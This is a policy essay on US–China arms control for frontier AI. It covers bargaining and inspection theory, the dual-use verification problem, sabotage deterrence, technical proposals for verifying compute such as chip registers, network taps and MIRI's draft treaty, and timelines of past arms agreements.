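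How severe the problem is depends on how much power superintelligence would bring. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers published by RAND, includes conflicting views on this. Fearon argues that AI will not end mutual nuclear vulnerability, because nobody could test a disarming first strike in the real world and a defender could respond with decoys or other ways of delivering its weapons. If he is right, a nuclear-armed China would keep a good deal of bargaining power even after losing the race. Karl Mueller replies, in effect, that leaders act on what they believe, so a Chinese leader who wrongly expected to lose his deterrent might still attack to prevent that.

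### Inspections that reveal too much

Coe and Vaynman think fear of cheating explains too little about why states refuse limits, because a state can always prove its compliance by letting the other side inspect it. They ask why states so often refuse inspection.

In their model, one state can secretly try to build a weapon while another watches for signs of it. The first state keeps to a deal only if

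δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

The left side is what a cheat expects to lose. S is the value of the deal, which the cheat forfeits if its secret effort succeeds and becomes known (probability λ in each period), or if the effort hasn't yet succeeded but the other side detects it (probability τ). The right side is what the cheat expects to gain. G is how much better off a successful cheat is than one that gets caught and punished, and k is the cost of trying. The factor δ gives the next period less weight than this one. If AI systems automated AI research, λ and G would probably both rise, because a secret project would succeed sooner and win more. Deterring cheating would then require better monitoring.

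This sets a minimum for τ. But inspectors who check for one weapon may also learn about a base's defences or other weapons, which would help their government in a war. If they learn enough, their government may prefer to exploit that knowledge rather than keep the deal, so τ also has a maximum. A deal is possible only if the minimum lies below the maximum. If inspections exposed nothing except compliance, some deal would always work, however tempting it was to cheat. Coe and Vaynman show that their main results still hold when both sides can arm.

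#### Evidence from earlier arms races

Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspections. Most of the disputes were over Saddam Hussein's palaces and the security office that both hid weapons work and protected him. The CIA had placed agents in earlier inspection teams, and the United States was helping people who wanted to overthrow him. Senior American officials nevertheless took his refusals as evidence of hidden weapons. If the Chinese government turned inspectors away from a data centre, the Americans could easily make the same mistake.

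Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which spies could count under construction, but not aircraft or armies. Britain opposed inspections of its forces partly because they would have shown how weak those forces were. China might have a similar reason to keep foreigners away from its chips if it had fewer or worse ones than its rivals assumed.

In the 1980s, the United States proposed inspecting Soviet missile sites anytime and anywhere, then decided it could not accept such inspections at home. The two sides settled for more limited checks, including a sensor at one factory that would show whether a missile leaving the gate was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. The equivalent for AI would be a device that reports how a cluster is being used without exposing the model or the customers' data. Whether anyone can build such a device is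 a technical question.

These cases support the theory well, but Coe and Vaynman chose them, and other scholars give more weight to domestic politics. Coe and Vaynman reply that domestic opponents succeed largely because inspections safe enough to allow are too weak to convince them.

#### An illustrative calculation

Suppose that complying with an AI limit is worth 10 to each side, undetected cheating is worth 40, getting caught costs 20, and having no deal is worth nothing. Let p be the probability that inspectors detect cheating. A side complies if

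10 ≥ 40(1 − p) − 20p

so p must reach 0.5. Let inspections at that level cost each side 30p² in exposed secrets. The cost rises faster than p because the last places to be opened are usually the most sensitive. At p = 0.5 it is 7.5, which leaves each side 2.5 better off than without a deal.

If the prize for cheating rises to 70, p must reach 0.67. The loss from inspections is then 13.3, more than the deal is worth. The table shows some other variations.

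| Case | Prize for cheating | Cost of being caught | Detection needed | Cost of inspections | Net value of the deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 40 | 20 | 0.50 | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| Larger prize | 70 | 20 | 0.67 | 13.3 | −3.3 |
| Larger prize, inspections that expose a third less | 70 | 20 | 0.67 | 8.9 | 1.1 |
| Larger prize, heavier punishment | 70 | 60 | 0.46 | 6.4 | 3.6 |
| Original prize, no punishment | 40 | 0 | 0.75 | 16.9 | −6.9 |

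With the original inspections and punishment, a prize above about 51 rules out a deal. Less revealing inspections or a heavier punishment can make a deal possible above that level. Weak punishment is probably the most realistic worry. NIPP (2026), a US think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington is reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the agreement. If a state expects that reluctance, inspections have to be much more intrusive to deter it from cheating.

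The calculation assumes that only inspections detect cheating. If satellites and spies could already detect half of all cheating, the starting deal would need no inspectors and each side would keep the full 10.

### AI and the "dead zone"

Checking compliance is harder when a weapon looks like something civilians use. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) examined how easily outsiders can tell the military uses of 24 technologies from their civilian ones, and how widely armed forces and the economy use each technology. Inspectors need to see more when the uses are hard to tell apart, and if the technology is also widely used, they will see more that has nothing to do with the agreement. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination a "dead zone", in which they expect arms control to fail.

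Nuclear technology has only the first problem, that civilian and military uses are hard to tell apart. The same plant can make fuel for a power station or a bomb, so inspectors have to go inside, but they learn little about the country's other forces. Satellites moved into the dead zone, where both problems apply, in the 1970s, when their uses multiplied and became harder to distinguish. Three rounds of talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. Soviet negotiators wanted the ban to cover the US Space Shuttle. The Americans said it was a civilian vehicle but struggled to find a way to prove it.

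Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone too. Military and civilian systems may differ only in their code, and governments will not want foreigners to read code that much of the army and economy depends on.

That is a strong argument against a ban on military AI. It applies less well to a cap on frontier training, because inspectors can enforce a cap on all large training runs without knowing what a model is for. Coe and Vaynman mention a similar option from the interwar years. The great powers could have banned all motor vehicles, including civilian ones, which would have made hidden preparations for mechanised war much easier to spot. Giving up civilian vehicles would have been an absurd sacrifice. A general cap on AI training would also sacrifice valuable civilian uses, though far fewer.

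Another reason for caution is that Vaynman and Volpe's prediction about AI extends their findings beyond the kinds of cases they tested. They left out technologies that serve only as components of weapons or improve other weapons, and they describe AI as an enabling technology. Even so, a data centre that holds commercial secrets and serves military customers is difficult to inspect, whatever the purpose.

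Ferguson (2026), in *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race*, is more pessimistic. He thinks reliable verification is nearly impossible because people can conceal or falsify software and training data. His argument is convincing for drones and small open models, his main concern, but much less so for clusters of thousands of chips.

Vaynman and Volpe suggest that governments regulate behaviour instead of capabilities, although governments could then respond only after the damage was done. The promise about human involvement in military decisions fits this approach, but a foreign government can hardly observe whether a human was involved. In the later collection by Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would require military AI to carry recognisable markers or run on distinct hardware. This would make military systems easier to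 monitor but would not stop a civilian laboratory from losing control of its own model.

### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race, although both would prefer mutual restraint. In a stag hunt, named for hunters who can catch a stag together or a hare alone, each side does best by showing restraint if the other does and by racing if the other races. The main obstacle is then doubt about what the rival will do, because neither side would gain by cheating on a partner that complies.

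A government's belief that humans could lose control of AI can turn one game into the other. Suppose that racing creates the same risk of this whether one country races or both do, and that losing control would lower each country's payoff by 20, no matter which one built the system. The table shows one government's payoffs.

| Outcome | No risk of losing control | 10% risk | 20% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
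| Both limit AI | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| It races and the rival limits AI | 5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Both race | 1 | −1.1 | −3.2 |
| It limits AI and the rival races | 0 | −2 | −4 |
| Confidence in the rival needed before limiting AI | No level is enough | 64% | 21% |

Without the risk, this is a prisoner's dilemma. When the risk exceeds 8%, a government does better under mutual limits than by racing alone, and the game becomes a stag hunt. A government that fears the risk more also needs less confidence that its rival will comply. In the table, the confidence required falls from 64% to 21%, so more fearful governments could accept weaker verification.

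However, both governments have to be frightened. If one sees no risk, it will race, and the other's best response is to race too. Something like this happened in the "Optimal China" game, in which the Chinese leadership feared losing control and the Americans did not.

The result also depends on the assumption that a second country joining the race adds no danger. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Miles Brundage argues that competition makes companies and countries cut corners on safety. If one country racing alone meant a 10% risk and two racing raised it above about 14%, a government with these payoffs would stop even if its rival didn't. Kokotajlo proposes that the United States regulate its own companies first, which makes more sense if a second country racing adds this much risk.

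Fearon distrusts this use of games because the payoffs the analyst chooses largely determine the result. He thinks the prisoner's dilemma describes how a deal is enforced once its terms are settled, and that states almost always have to bargain over those terms first. His criticism applies to the table, which gives each side 3 if both limit AI. A real limit might give one side 5 and the other 1, and two frightened governments would still have to bargain over that split.

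### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

The compute destruction in Plan A requires a treaty, but rivals might restrain each other without any agreement. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, describes a standoff called mutual assured AI malfunction. Neither country makes a bid for dominance through AI, because each knows the other would sabotage the project with cyberattacks or, if necessary, strikes on data centres.

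The threat is most useful to the country that is behind. Retaliation in kind may not deter that country because, as Mueller and two co-authors noted, it could willingly accept damage to its own projects in exchange for a greater loss to its rival. A credible Chinese ability to disrupt American projects would therefore give China something to bargain with. The United States could expect to gain less from racing, which would make a limit more attractive.

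Mueller, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, identifies several weaknesses:

- The American AI industry is large and varied, so it is hard to cripple. Leaving it deliberately exposed, to reassure China, would be difficult physically and politically.
- A major strike on either country could start a war between nuclear powers.
- A small covert attack is safer for the attacker but achieves less, and the victim may not be able to tell who did it.
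- A country that carries out such attacks looks more threatening, which undermines any attempt to reassure its rival.

The proposal also faces the problem of detection. A government can threaten only the projects it knows about, and without inspectors it depends on its spies. It might mistake a dangerous project for a harmless one until it is too late to respond, or attack a project that is harmless.

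In Powell's terms, sabotage by a country that fears falling behind results from an unsolved commitment problem. The threat of sabotage can keep the peace as long as the US and Chinese governments agree on what would provoke an attack. Nuclear powers had decades to work this out, but neither government has said publicly what kind of AI project it would attack.

Sabotage could both help and hinder an agreement. A treaty could use it to punish violations, and in the earlier calculation a heavier punishment made a deal possible with less intrusive inspections. But once data centres are targets, an inspector's knowledge of their layout and power supply becomes more dangerous, so each exposed secret does more harm. If the harm from inspections in that example doubled when the punishment became heavier, it would be 12.8 and the deal would fail again. Sabotage seems more likely to get governments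 to negotiate than to help them agree on inspections.

### Before, during and after a clear lead

*Before anyone has a clear lead*, each side can rely more on the other's promises because neither expects the other to become overwhelmingly strong. Cheating in secret would gain either side less, so fairly light inspections might deter it. Both governments should also find equal terms easier to accept when neither knows whom they would favour. But both may think they will win, and leaders who have not yet seen dangerous AI may fear it too little to give anything up. It is therefore easier to design an early agreement than to persuade governments to want one. Vaynman and Volpe add that many scholars consider rough parity essential, and that China seems unwilling to consider arms control until it has caught up.

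*While a lead is opening quickly*, the commitment and inspection problems are worst. The country behind has reason to act before it is too late, and the growing gains from cheating require inspections that neither side can accept. Kreps argues that long uncertainty about rivals' progress is more dangerous than AI itself, and that a faster, more transparent race could be more stable. But governments in a close race have strong reasons to hide their progress.

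Fear of losing control could offset some of this. In the inspection example, a prize of 70 ruled out a deal. If a government thought its own secret project had a one in four chance of escaping control, with a loss of 20 if it did, the expected prize would fall to 47.5 and a deal would be just possible again. A warning shot that raised this fear would help, unless it also raised the apparent prize.

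*After one side has a clear lead*, the rivals can more easily agree on who would win, and the side that is behind will accept worse terms. The leader has less reason to limit itself and may not keep its word for long. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, the deal comes at this point. If Fearon is right about nuclear weapons, China could still do serious damage in a conflict, but a deal made this late would probably constrain the leader less than its rival.

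Domestic politics may matter as much as which country is ahead in AI. Jane Vaynman argues that uncertainty from leadership changes or social unrest can make arms control possible between adversaries, according to a summary of her book (New Books Network, *Enemies in Agreement*, 2026). On that view, a new American president in January 2029 or a change of leader in Beijing could make a deal possible even if neither country's position in the AI race had changed.

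## Technical studies of verification

Several of these theories depend on how well one government can check the other's AI work, and on how much else it learns while checking. Engineers started working on this practical problem only recently. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Mauricio Baker and four colleagues, found only a handful of research papers devoted to it between 2023 and 2025. Many of the technologies Baker's paper describes do not exist yet or have not been tested against a serious attempt to defeat them.

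### What a government would need to know

To enforce a cap on training, each government needs to know how many advanced chips the other has, where they are, and whether they are training new models or only running existing ones (inference). Telling training from inference is the hardest part, because the same chips can do both in the same building.

Baker and colleagues divide the work into four checks:

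- trained models and their outputs came about in the way the operator declared;
- those models, their data and their code meet the agreed rule;
- the operator has accounted for all the computing in its known data centres;
- nobody has a hidden data centre, or a scattered collection of chips, large enough to break the rule.

A government that wants to cheat will do so where detection is least likely. Suppose inspectors would catch 99% of violations in declared data centres but only 20% of violations in hidden ones. The government would use a hidden data centre, so its chance of being caught would be 20%, and better equipment at the declared sites wouldn't raise it.

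The paper covers only large-scale AI, which it defines as AI that uses thousands of high-end chips for several months. This limit spares universities and small companies from inspection. It also leaves a gap, since a state that already had a dangerous model might be able to do harm with far fewer chips.

### Counting chips

A count of new chips would begin at the factory. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the world's most advanced AI chips, according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). Inspectors at its factories could use existing technology to track each chip to a registered data centre.

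However, ordinary commercial checks have already failed at this stage. *The H20 Problem*, by the US think tank IFP, reports that the Chinese company Huawei used shell companies to buy more than two million advanced chip dies, the pieces of silicon that hold a chip's circuits, from TSMC. The US government found out afterwards and tightened the rules on how factories vet their customers. Treaty inspectors would be harder to fool because they could visit the chips' stated destination, but the case shows that a manufacturer can know exactly what it made without knowing who has it.

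Chips already sold are a bigger problem. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, reported in June that nobody was sure how many restricted chips Chinese firms had bought through subsidiaries abroad. New guidance from the US Commerce Department let firms keep running chips they had bought without a licence. C4ADS (2026), a US nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, traced 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million, enough to buy roughly 430 H100s at the price Scher and colleagues use.

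That number is tiny, but it includes only what investigators could trace. C4ADS also examined Megaspeed International, whose ultimate owners may have ties to China. Megaspeed imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware from 2022 to 2025, enough to buy up to about 150,000 H100s. Unclear ownership doesn't prove that any chips were diverted, but inspectors who had to account for nearly every chip would have to resolve such questions about a buyer that large.

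Knowing a chip's location is not enough either. The US House Select Committee on the CCP found that Chinese companies get around chip controls by renting computing power through the cloud. A register would therefore have to show who uses each large cluster as well as who owns it.

Governments could also search for data centres, but this works less well. Thirty thousand H100s, at up to 700 watts each, draw about 21 megawatts before cooling, and many ordinary industrial sites use that much. Developers are also learning to train one model across several sites, so there may be no single large building to find. Satellite images can show inspectors where to look but not what a data centre is computing, and Baker and colleagues treat them as a supplement to stronger methods.

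### Watching what the chips do

If an agreement stops all AI computing at a site, inspectors only have to confirm that the chips are off. But most proposals let companies keep serving customers, so verification requires distinguishing permitted inference from forbidden training. Baker and colleagues describe three technical ways to do this.

Security features built into the chips could log what each chip does. The logs would give the most complete view, and companies already use some versions of these features to protect their own data. But the inspecting government would have to trust hardware that its rival may have designed or altered, and owners might have to replace older chips.

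Network taps are separate devices that copy the data passing between chips, so that inspectors can compare it with what the operator declared. Analog sensors measure physical quantities such as power use, which indicate how much computing a cluster has done in total. Both methods could work on at least some existing hardware. Sensors are limited by their margin of error. If inspectors estimate from the readings that a cluster did 100 units of computing and the operator can explain 92, the other 8 could come from a secret project or from an error in the estimate.

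#### A design built on network taps

The most detailed recent design comes from Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*. Cankaya works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit behind the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. The system would work in four steps:

1. Taps record the traffic of the AI servers. The record stays in the data centre, and the inspectors receive only a hash of it, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed the record.
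2. Later, the inspectors pick some hashes at random and ask for the records behind them.
3. The operator enters those records into a sealed group of computers with no outside connection, which reruns the work and checks that it matches.
4. The computers release an answer in a form that both governments agreed beforehand, such as whether a job ran an approved model.

Random sampling makes this practical. If inspectors check one job in a thousand, an operator who hides a thousand forbidden jobs has a 37% chance of escaping detection. With five thousand, the chance falls below 1%. Training a large model involves many more separate computations than that, so inspectors should detect it even with sparse checks, provided the taps capture all the traffic.

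Cankaya assumes that neither government will trust any chip it did not make, so each would install its own very simple devices and compare results. The design also depends on guards, cameras and control over who enters the building, because nobody can yet make hardware that reliably reveals tampering by a highly capable state. Inspectors would not need to examine the inside of every chip, but someone would have to monitor the wiring.

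False alarms may be the most awkward problem. Cankaya expects the system to screen millions of jobs a day. If one legitimate job in a million failed to match because of a software fault or a random hardware error, the system would report a few unexplained mismatches every day. Treating each one as cheating would soon wreck the agreement, but if the inspecting government dismissed them all, the other side could cheat and blame the mismatches on errors. Cankaya wants the two sides to test the system for typical errors first and agree on steps for a deeper investigation, ending in a finding of either malfunction or malice. Engineers can reduce the number of mismatches, but the governments would still have to agree on who makes that finding.

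The cost of verification equipment is unlikely to stop a deal, even if current estimates are ten times too low. *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, by Cankaya, estimates that taps between a data centre and the outside world would cost less than 0.01% as much as the site. Much more data flows inside the building, so taps there would probably have to be installed in phases. Cankaya's target for the whole system is below 10% of the cost of the monitored hardware, and ideally below 1%. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising the interview with Kokotajlo, put Plan A's equipment at 0.1–1% of the cost of each new data centre, plus an initial outlay of less than $10 billion. All of this equipment is still unproven, and Cankaya published the design partly to invite experts to find its mistakes.

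### Asking people

The other three of the six layers that Baker and colleagues describe are interviews, whistleblower programmes and ordinary intelligence work. Governments could start using these soonest because they need little new technology. They can also expose hidden sites that network taps would not reach, but nobody knows how well these methods would work.

Suppose a secret project needs 200 people who understand what they are doing. If each has a 1% chance per year of telling foreign inspectors, the project has a 13% chance of staying secret for a year. If each has a 0.1% chance, that rises to 82%. The result depends almost entirely on loyalty and fear, which vary greatly between countries and which the inspecting government can hardly measure. A whistleblower programme in China would also have to protect people from their own state.

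The six layers are valuable in combination because they fail for different reasons. Three independent layers that each caught half of all violations would together catch 87.5%. However, the six layers would not be fully independent, because a government that controls the staff, guards and records could weaken several at once.

| Method | What it can show | Main weakness | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
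| Chip records and factory inspectors | How many new chips exist and where they go | Chips already sold or smuggled; rented use | Feasible now at factories; slower for old chips |
| Inspectors in data centres | Which chips are present and whether they are off | Hard to tell training from inference by looking | Needs access more than technology |
| Network taps | Whether recorded work matches declared work | Sensitive data; heavy traffic inside a site | Taps at the boundary look feasible; full analysis unproven |
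| Power and other sensors | Total computing done | Small violations fit within the margin of error | Needs research and trials |
| Features inside chips | The most detail about each chip's work | Trust in the maker; older chips may need replacing | Commercial versions exist; treaty-grade ones do not |
| Satellite and electricity data | Where large sites may be | Does not show what they compute | Available as a supplement |
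| Interviews and whistleblowers | Hidden sites and forbidden research | Depends on loyalty and fear | Soonest; effectiveness unknown |

### MIRI's draft treaty

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, published in November 2025, shows how much verification a near-total halt would require. A council led by the United States and China would govern the agreement, and a technical body would coordinate the inspections. Each country could also continue to gather its own intelligence, so neither would depend entirely on the inspections.

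Intelligence agencies and police in the member states would first find the existing chips, using sales records, mandatory reports, electricity use, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections. Owners would then have to move large groups of chips into monitored sites. Scher and colleagues reject voluntary registration because each government would assume that the other was holding chips back. They also reject monitoring only new chips and letting the old ones become a smaller share of the total, because they think the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips.

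The draft's limits fit together fairly well at first. The 16 H100s that anyone may keep without monitoring, running at 40% of their maximum speed, would reach the approval threshold of 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP in about 18 days but would need almost five years to reach the ban at 10<sup>24</sup>. But if efficiency triples every year, in four years the same chips could match a model trained today with 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in about three weeks.

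The draft's restrictions on research also guard against sudden jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of normal progress. They argue that inspectors could police the ban because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research. Inspectors would interview these people and check that approved training runs use only methods on an agreed list. A new method in a run would suggest that someone had done forbidden research.

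This would work better inside monitored data centres than outside them. A clever idea may need only a few people and a small experiment, and a researcher can keep it in his head. The drafters admit that methods needing much less hardware could make the treaty ineffective.

Article VII of the treaty text published with the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* lists ways to help inspectors check chip use: tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power, heat and network traffic, and rerunning declared work at a facility belonging to the inspectorate. Rerunning work there would take confidential material out of the operator's building, which Cankaya's newer design avoids. That makes Cankaya's design easier for a company or an army to accept, although it depends on equipment that still needs testing. Scher and colleagues also expect features inside the chips to replace some of the inspectors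 eventually.

The treaty would come in stages, with disclosures and trials before the limit, so each side could find faults while it still has little to lose from them. But chips would keep spreading in the meantime, and Scher and colleagues expect governments to become more likely to build secret facilities as they recognise AI's value.

### Plan A's declared sites

Plan A would instead let AI development continue under supervision. *Introducing Plan A* describes how the two governments would jointly control the supply of new chips, locate existing chips and move nearly all of them to licensed data centres called "whitesites". Each country would send auditors to the other's whitesites to check that nobody had removed or altered the monitoring equipment. Other auditors would work in the factories of companies such as TSMC in Taiwan, Intel in the United States and SMIC in China.

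Some of these sites would be allowed to run models but not to train them. The main proposed safeguard is to restrict the connections between racks of chips. Racks must constantly exchange huge updates to train a large model in the usual way, but they mostly send and receive text when serving customers. An update for a model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, is a trillion bytes. Sending it over a link limited to 10 megabytes per second would take about 28 hours, and ordinary training needs a great many such exchanges. The proposal also includes regularly wiping the chips' memory and recomputing random samples.

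Limiting connections reveals no secrets and should do little harm to customer services, although applications that use a lot of video would need faster links than those that use text. But researchers are developing ways to train models with far less communication, because companies want to combine distant data centres. There is little evidence on how well these methods work for the largest models, so nobody can say how much the limit would slow someone determined to cheat.

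#### How many chips would the auditors find?

Alexander concludes from the team's figure of 98.5% for existing chips that at least that share of China's chips would be at sites Americans could audit. The team's own estimate is less reassuring: China could obtain 0.1–1.4% of the *world's* AI compute (80% interval) without giving unambiguous evidence of a violation, if the US carried out the plan competently and China began diverting chips a year before the deal. This estimate comes from the scenario's supplement on secret projects, as quoted by a reader in the comments on *Additional research for Plan A*.

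The same amount of compute is a much larger percentage of China's stock than of the world's. In *AI 2027*, China had about 12% of the world's compute. If it still had that share when the deal began, the hidden compute would be 0.8–12% of China's stock. The upper end is about eight times the 1.5% that Alexander's summary suggests. The team says its members had different intuitions about secret projects and remain very uncertain.

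### What the missing chips could do

Suppose a country has 2 million H100-class chips, a round number chosen for illustration, and inspectors cannot account for 1.5% of them. That leaves 30,000 chips. An H100 can perform about 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second at the precision that developers commonly use for training, and in practice they might get 40% of that. The hidden chips would then deliver

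30,000 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4 = 1.2 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations per second.

A training run of 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would take about 480 days, which is long enough for a whistleblower to come forward or for spies to notice it.

Better algorithms shorten the training run. If efficiency triples every year, a project that starts a year later needs a third of the operations to train an equally capable model. The table shows how long the run would take for three sizes of hidden chip stock and different start dates. The middle row uses 12% of the same 2 million chips. The last row uses 1.5 million H100 equivalents, the Plan A team's median estimate for a secret project before allowing for the chance of detection.

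| Hidden chips (H100 equivalents) | Start now | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 480 days | 160 days | 54 days | 18 days |
| 240,000 | 60 days | 20 days | 7 days | 2 days |
| 1.5 million | 10 days | 3 days | 1 day | Less than 1 day |

A secret project therefore gains very little at first by waiting for improvements. With 30,000 chips, a project that waits a year and then trains for 160 days finishes later than one that starts at once. The project that starts at once would finish in about 300 days if it could adopt each improvement during the run. The danger is greater later, when the same hidden chips can produce the model faster than inspectors could investigate a suspicion.

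The calculation leaves out the large amount of computing a secret project would use for experiments and failed runs, and the need to find staff and electricity without attracting attention. On the other hand, a project might start from a stolen or published model and need much less computing than a full training run.

If 1.5 million H100 equivalents were at most 1.4% of the world's compute, the total would be more than 100 million. The declared projects would then be using far more compute than the secret one, and their models would be well ahead of anything a 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP run could produce. This is why Plan A can accept a large hidden stock and still expect the secret project to need over a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

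MIRI's treaty has no such protection, because it stops the declared projects too. The 30,000 hidden chips would pass the treaty's limit of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in about 23 hours. Finding 98.5% of the chips might be enough for Plan A, but it would be far from enough for a halt at that level unless the ban on research also held or inspectors found the hidden sites by other means. The hidden *share* of compute matters most if the main fear is that a rival will gain a decisive lead, but if the fear is that anyone might build an AI that escapes control, the *number* of hidden chips matters, however large the declared projects are.

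### Secrets, exemptions and rules

The best of these designs try to solve the problem Coe and Vaynman identified, that inspectors learn too much. Cankaya's system would give inspectors a short answer instead of the underlying data. It also assumes that a hostile inspecting government would try to steal secrets through its own equipment, so the operator gets a copy of everything the taps send out. Plan A instead calls for publishing most research, so that there is less to hide.

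Military computing is harder to cover. If the armed forces are exempt, the fourth check fails, because a government can train the forbidden model at a military site. If they are not exempt, foreigners will have equipment in buildings that support the army. Harack and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, deliberately made pessimistic assumptions and still found workable ways to verify several kinds of agreement, but they expect severe political obstacles to detailed rules for AI in weapons and other mobile devices. A treaty about large data centres could exclude the weapons but might still have to cover the computers that train their software.

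Even perfect verification can show only whether both sides followed the rule. Baker and colleagues warn that someone still has to establish whether a limit on operations, or a passing score on a safety test, reduces the danger. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of Plan A, finds that the plan contains a great deal about making compute visible to governments but almost nothing about how they would decide which uses to permit. Two governments could therefore have a clear view of every data centre and still disagree about whether what they saw was acceptable.

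The equipment could also cause harm. A device that can block forbidden work can also block other work, and a register of every large cluster gives whoever controls it considerable power over companies and citizens. Baker and colleagues suggest keeping small-scale computing out of the system and requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

### From decision to working verification

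The simplest limit, a shutdown of large data centres, would be the quickest to verify. If both governments ordered one, inspectors could probably begin confirming within weeks of gaining access that the declared chips were off, and could cover most large sites within months. These inspections would not reveal hidden chips, and the cost of idle data centres would put both governments under pressure to restart them.

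A limit that allows inference but blocks training would take longer. Alexander, who has recommended grants to organisations building the technology, estimates that it is one to two years away. Cankaya wants a system that can be deployed in weeks or months using parts that factories already make, but that is a design requirement, and the period would begin only after testing. Baker and colleagues give no date and expect that cheats could get around both the taps and the built-in features until researchers make substantial progress. One to two years therefore seems an optimistic estimate for a first working system, and one that both governments trust would probably take longer. Treaty-grade features inside the chips would take several years, because companies would have to design and manufacture them and replace much of the existing stock of chips.

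If Alexander's estimate is right, a decision at the Miami summit in December 2026 would produce working equipment between the end of 2027 and the end of 2028. Kokotajlo's median estimate for the full automation of AI research is also the end of 2028. If serious work began only when Plan A's deal was struck in 2029, the equipment would arrive in 2030 or 2031, and the planned six-month pause in training would have to last one to two years.

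Governments can start this work before they agree on a limit. Harack and colleagues argue that research now would reduce the cost and security worries of a later agreement. Baker and colleagues suggest pilot programmes in which companies volunteer their data centres, and experts try to defeat the verification equipment. IFP recommends that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. The dialogue could begin with a joint test on a small cluster that holds no secrets.

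Chip accounting is the most urgent part of verification, because inspectors could install taps after the signing but could not easily reconstruct where several years' worth of chips had gone. The Plan A team's estimate assumes China starts diverting chips a year before the deal, and long, public negotiations would give either government at least that much warning.

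## How long past arms agreements took and lasted

The best guide to how long US–China negotiations on AI might take is how long earlier rivals took to reach arms agreements. There are few such agreements. Most concern nuclear weapons, and most of the bargaining was between Washington and Moscow.

### Fourteen agreements

In the table, "first proposal" is the date a government first publicly proposed roughly what the parties later signed. "Talks" is the date the negotiations that led to the agreement began, even if they broke off for a while. Both dates involve some judgement.

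The channels category includes rules for how armed forces behave when they meet, because those agreements also work mainly by getting the two sides to talk. The Partial Test Ban, which outlawed nuclear tests everywhere except underground, and the Biological Weapons Convention are binding treaties, but they appear here as declaratory commitments because neither provides for monitoring or inspection.

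| Agreement | Kind | First proposal | Talks | Signature | Entry into force | Verification | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US–Soviet hotline | Channel | Apr 1962 | Dec 1962 | Jun 1963 | Jun 1963 | None | Still in use |
| US–Soviet Incidents at Sea agreement | Channel | Apr 1968 | Oct 1971 | May 1972 | May 1972 | None | In force |
| Nuclear accident notification convention | Channel | May 1986 | Jul 1986 | Sep 1986 | Oct 1986 | None | In force |
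| US–China military memoranda | Channel | Jun 2013 | Unclear | Nov 2014 | Nov 2014 | None | In effect |
| Partial Test Ban | Declaratory | Apr 1954 | Oct 1958 | Aug 1963 | Oct 1963 | None agreed | In force |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Declaratory | Aug 1968 | Jul 1969 | Apr 1972 | Mar 1975 | None | In force |
| US–China cyber commitment | Declaratory | Jun 2013 | Sep 2015 | Sep 2015 | Sep 2015 | None | No formal end |
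| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) | Verified limit | Oct 1958 | Aug 1965 | Jul 1968 | Mar 1970 | International inspectors | In force |
| SALT I (missile launchers and missile defences) | Verified limit | Jan 1964 | Nov 1969 | May 1972 | Oct 1972 | Each side's satellites | Launcher freeze 1977; defence treaty 2002 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Verified limit | Mar 1972 | Mar 1980 | Jan 1993 | Apr 1997 | International inspectors | In force |
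| INF Treaty (intermediate-range missiles) | Verified limit | Dec 1979 | Oct 1980 | Dec 1987 | Jun 1988 | Mutual inspections | Aug 2019 |
| START I (long-range nuclear weapons) | Verified limit | May 1982 | Jun 1982 | Jul 1991 | Dec 1994 | Mutual inspections | Dec 2009 |
| Comprehensive Test Ban | Verified limit | Apr 1954 | Jan 1994 | Sep 1996 | Never | Global sensors; inspections only once in force | Not applicable |
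| New START (successor to START I) | Verified limit | Apr 2009 | May 2009 | Apr 2010 | Feb 2011 | Mutual inspections | Feb 2026 |

The next table gives the median durations in years, counting the Comprehensive Test Ban's wait for entry into force as longer than any other.

| Kind | Cases | Proposal to signature | Talks to signature | Proposal to entry into force | Talks to entry into force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
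| Channels | 4 (3 for talks) | 1.3 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| Declaratory commitments | 3 | 3.7 | 2.8 | 6.6 | 5.0 |
| Verified limits | 7 | 9.2 | 2.9 | 11.4 | 7.7 |

Verified limits took about seven times as long as channels to get from proposal to signature. The Partial Test Ban could also be counted as a verified limit, because each side could detect the other's tests with its own equipment, but including it would barely change that group's median. The figures for declaratory agreements are much less reliable because they rest on three very different cases, one of which took only weeks to negotiate.

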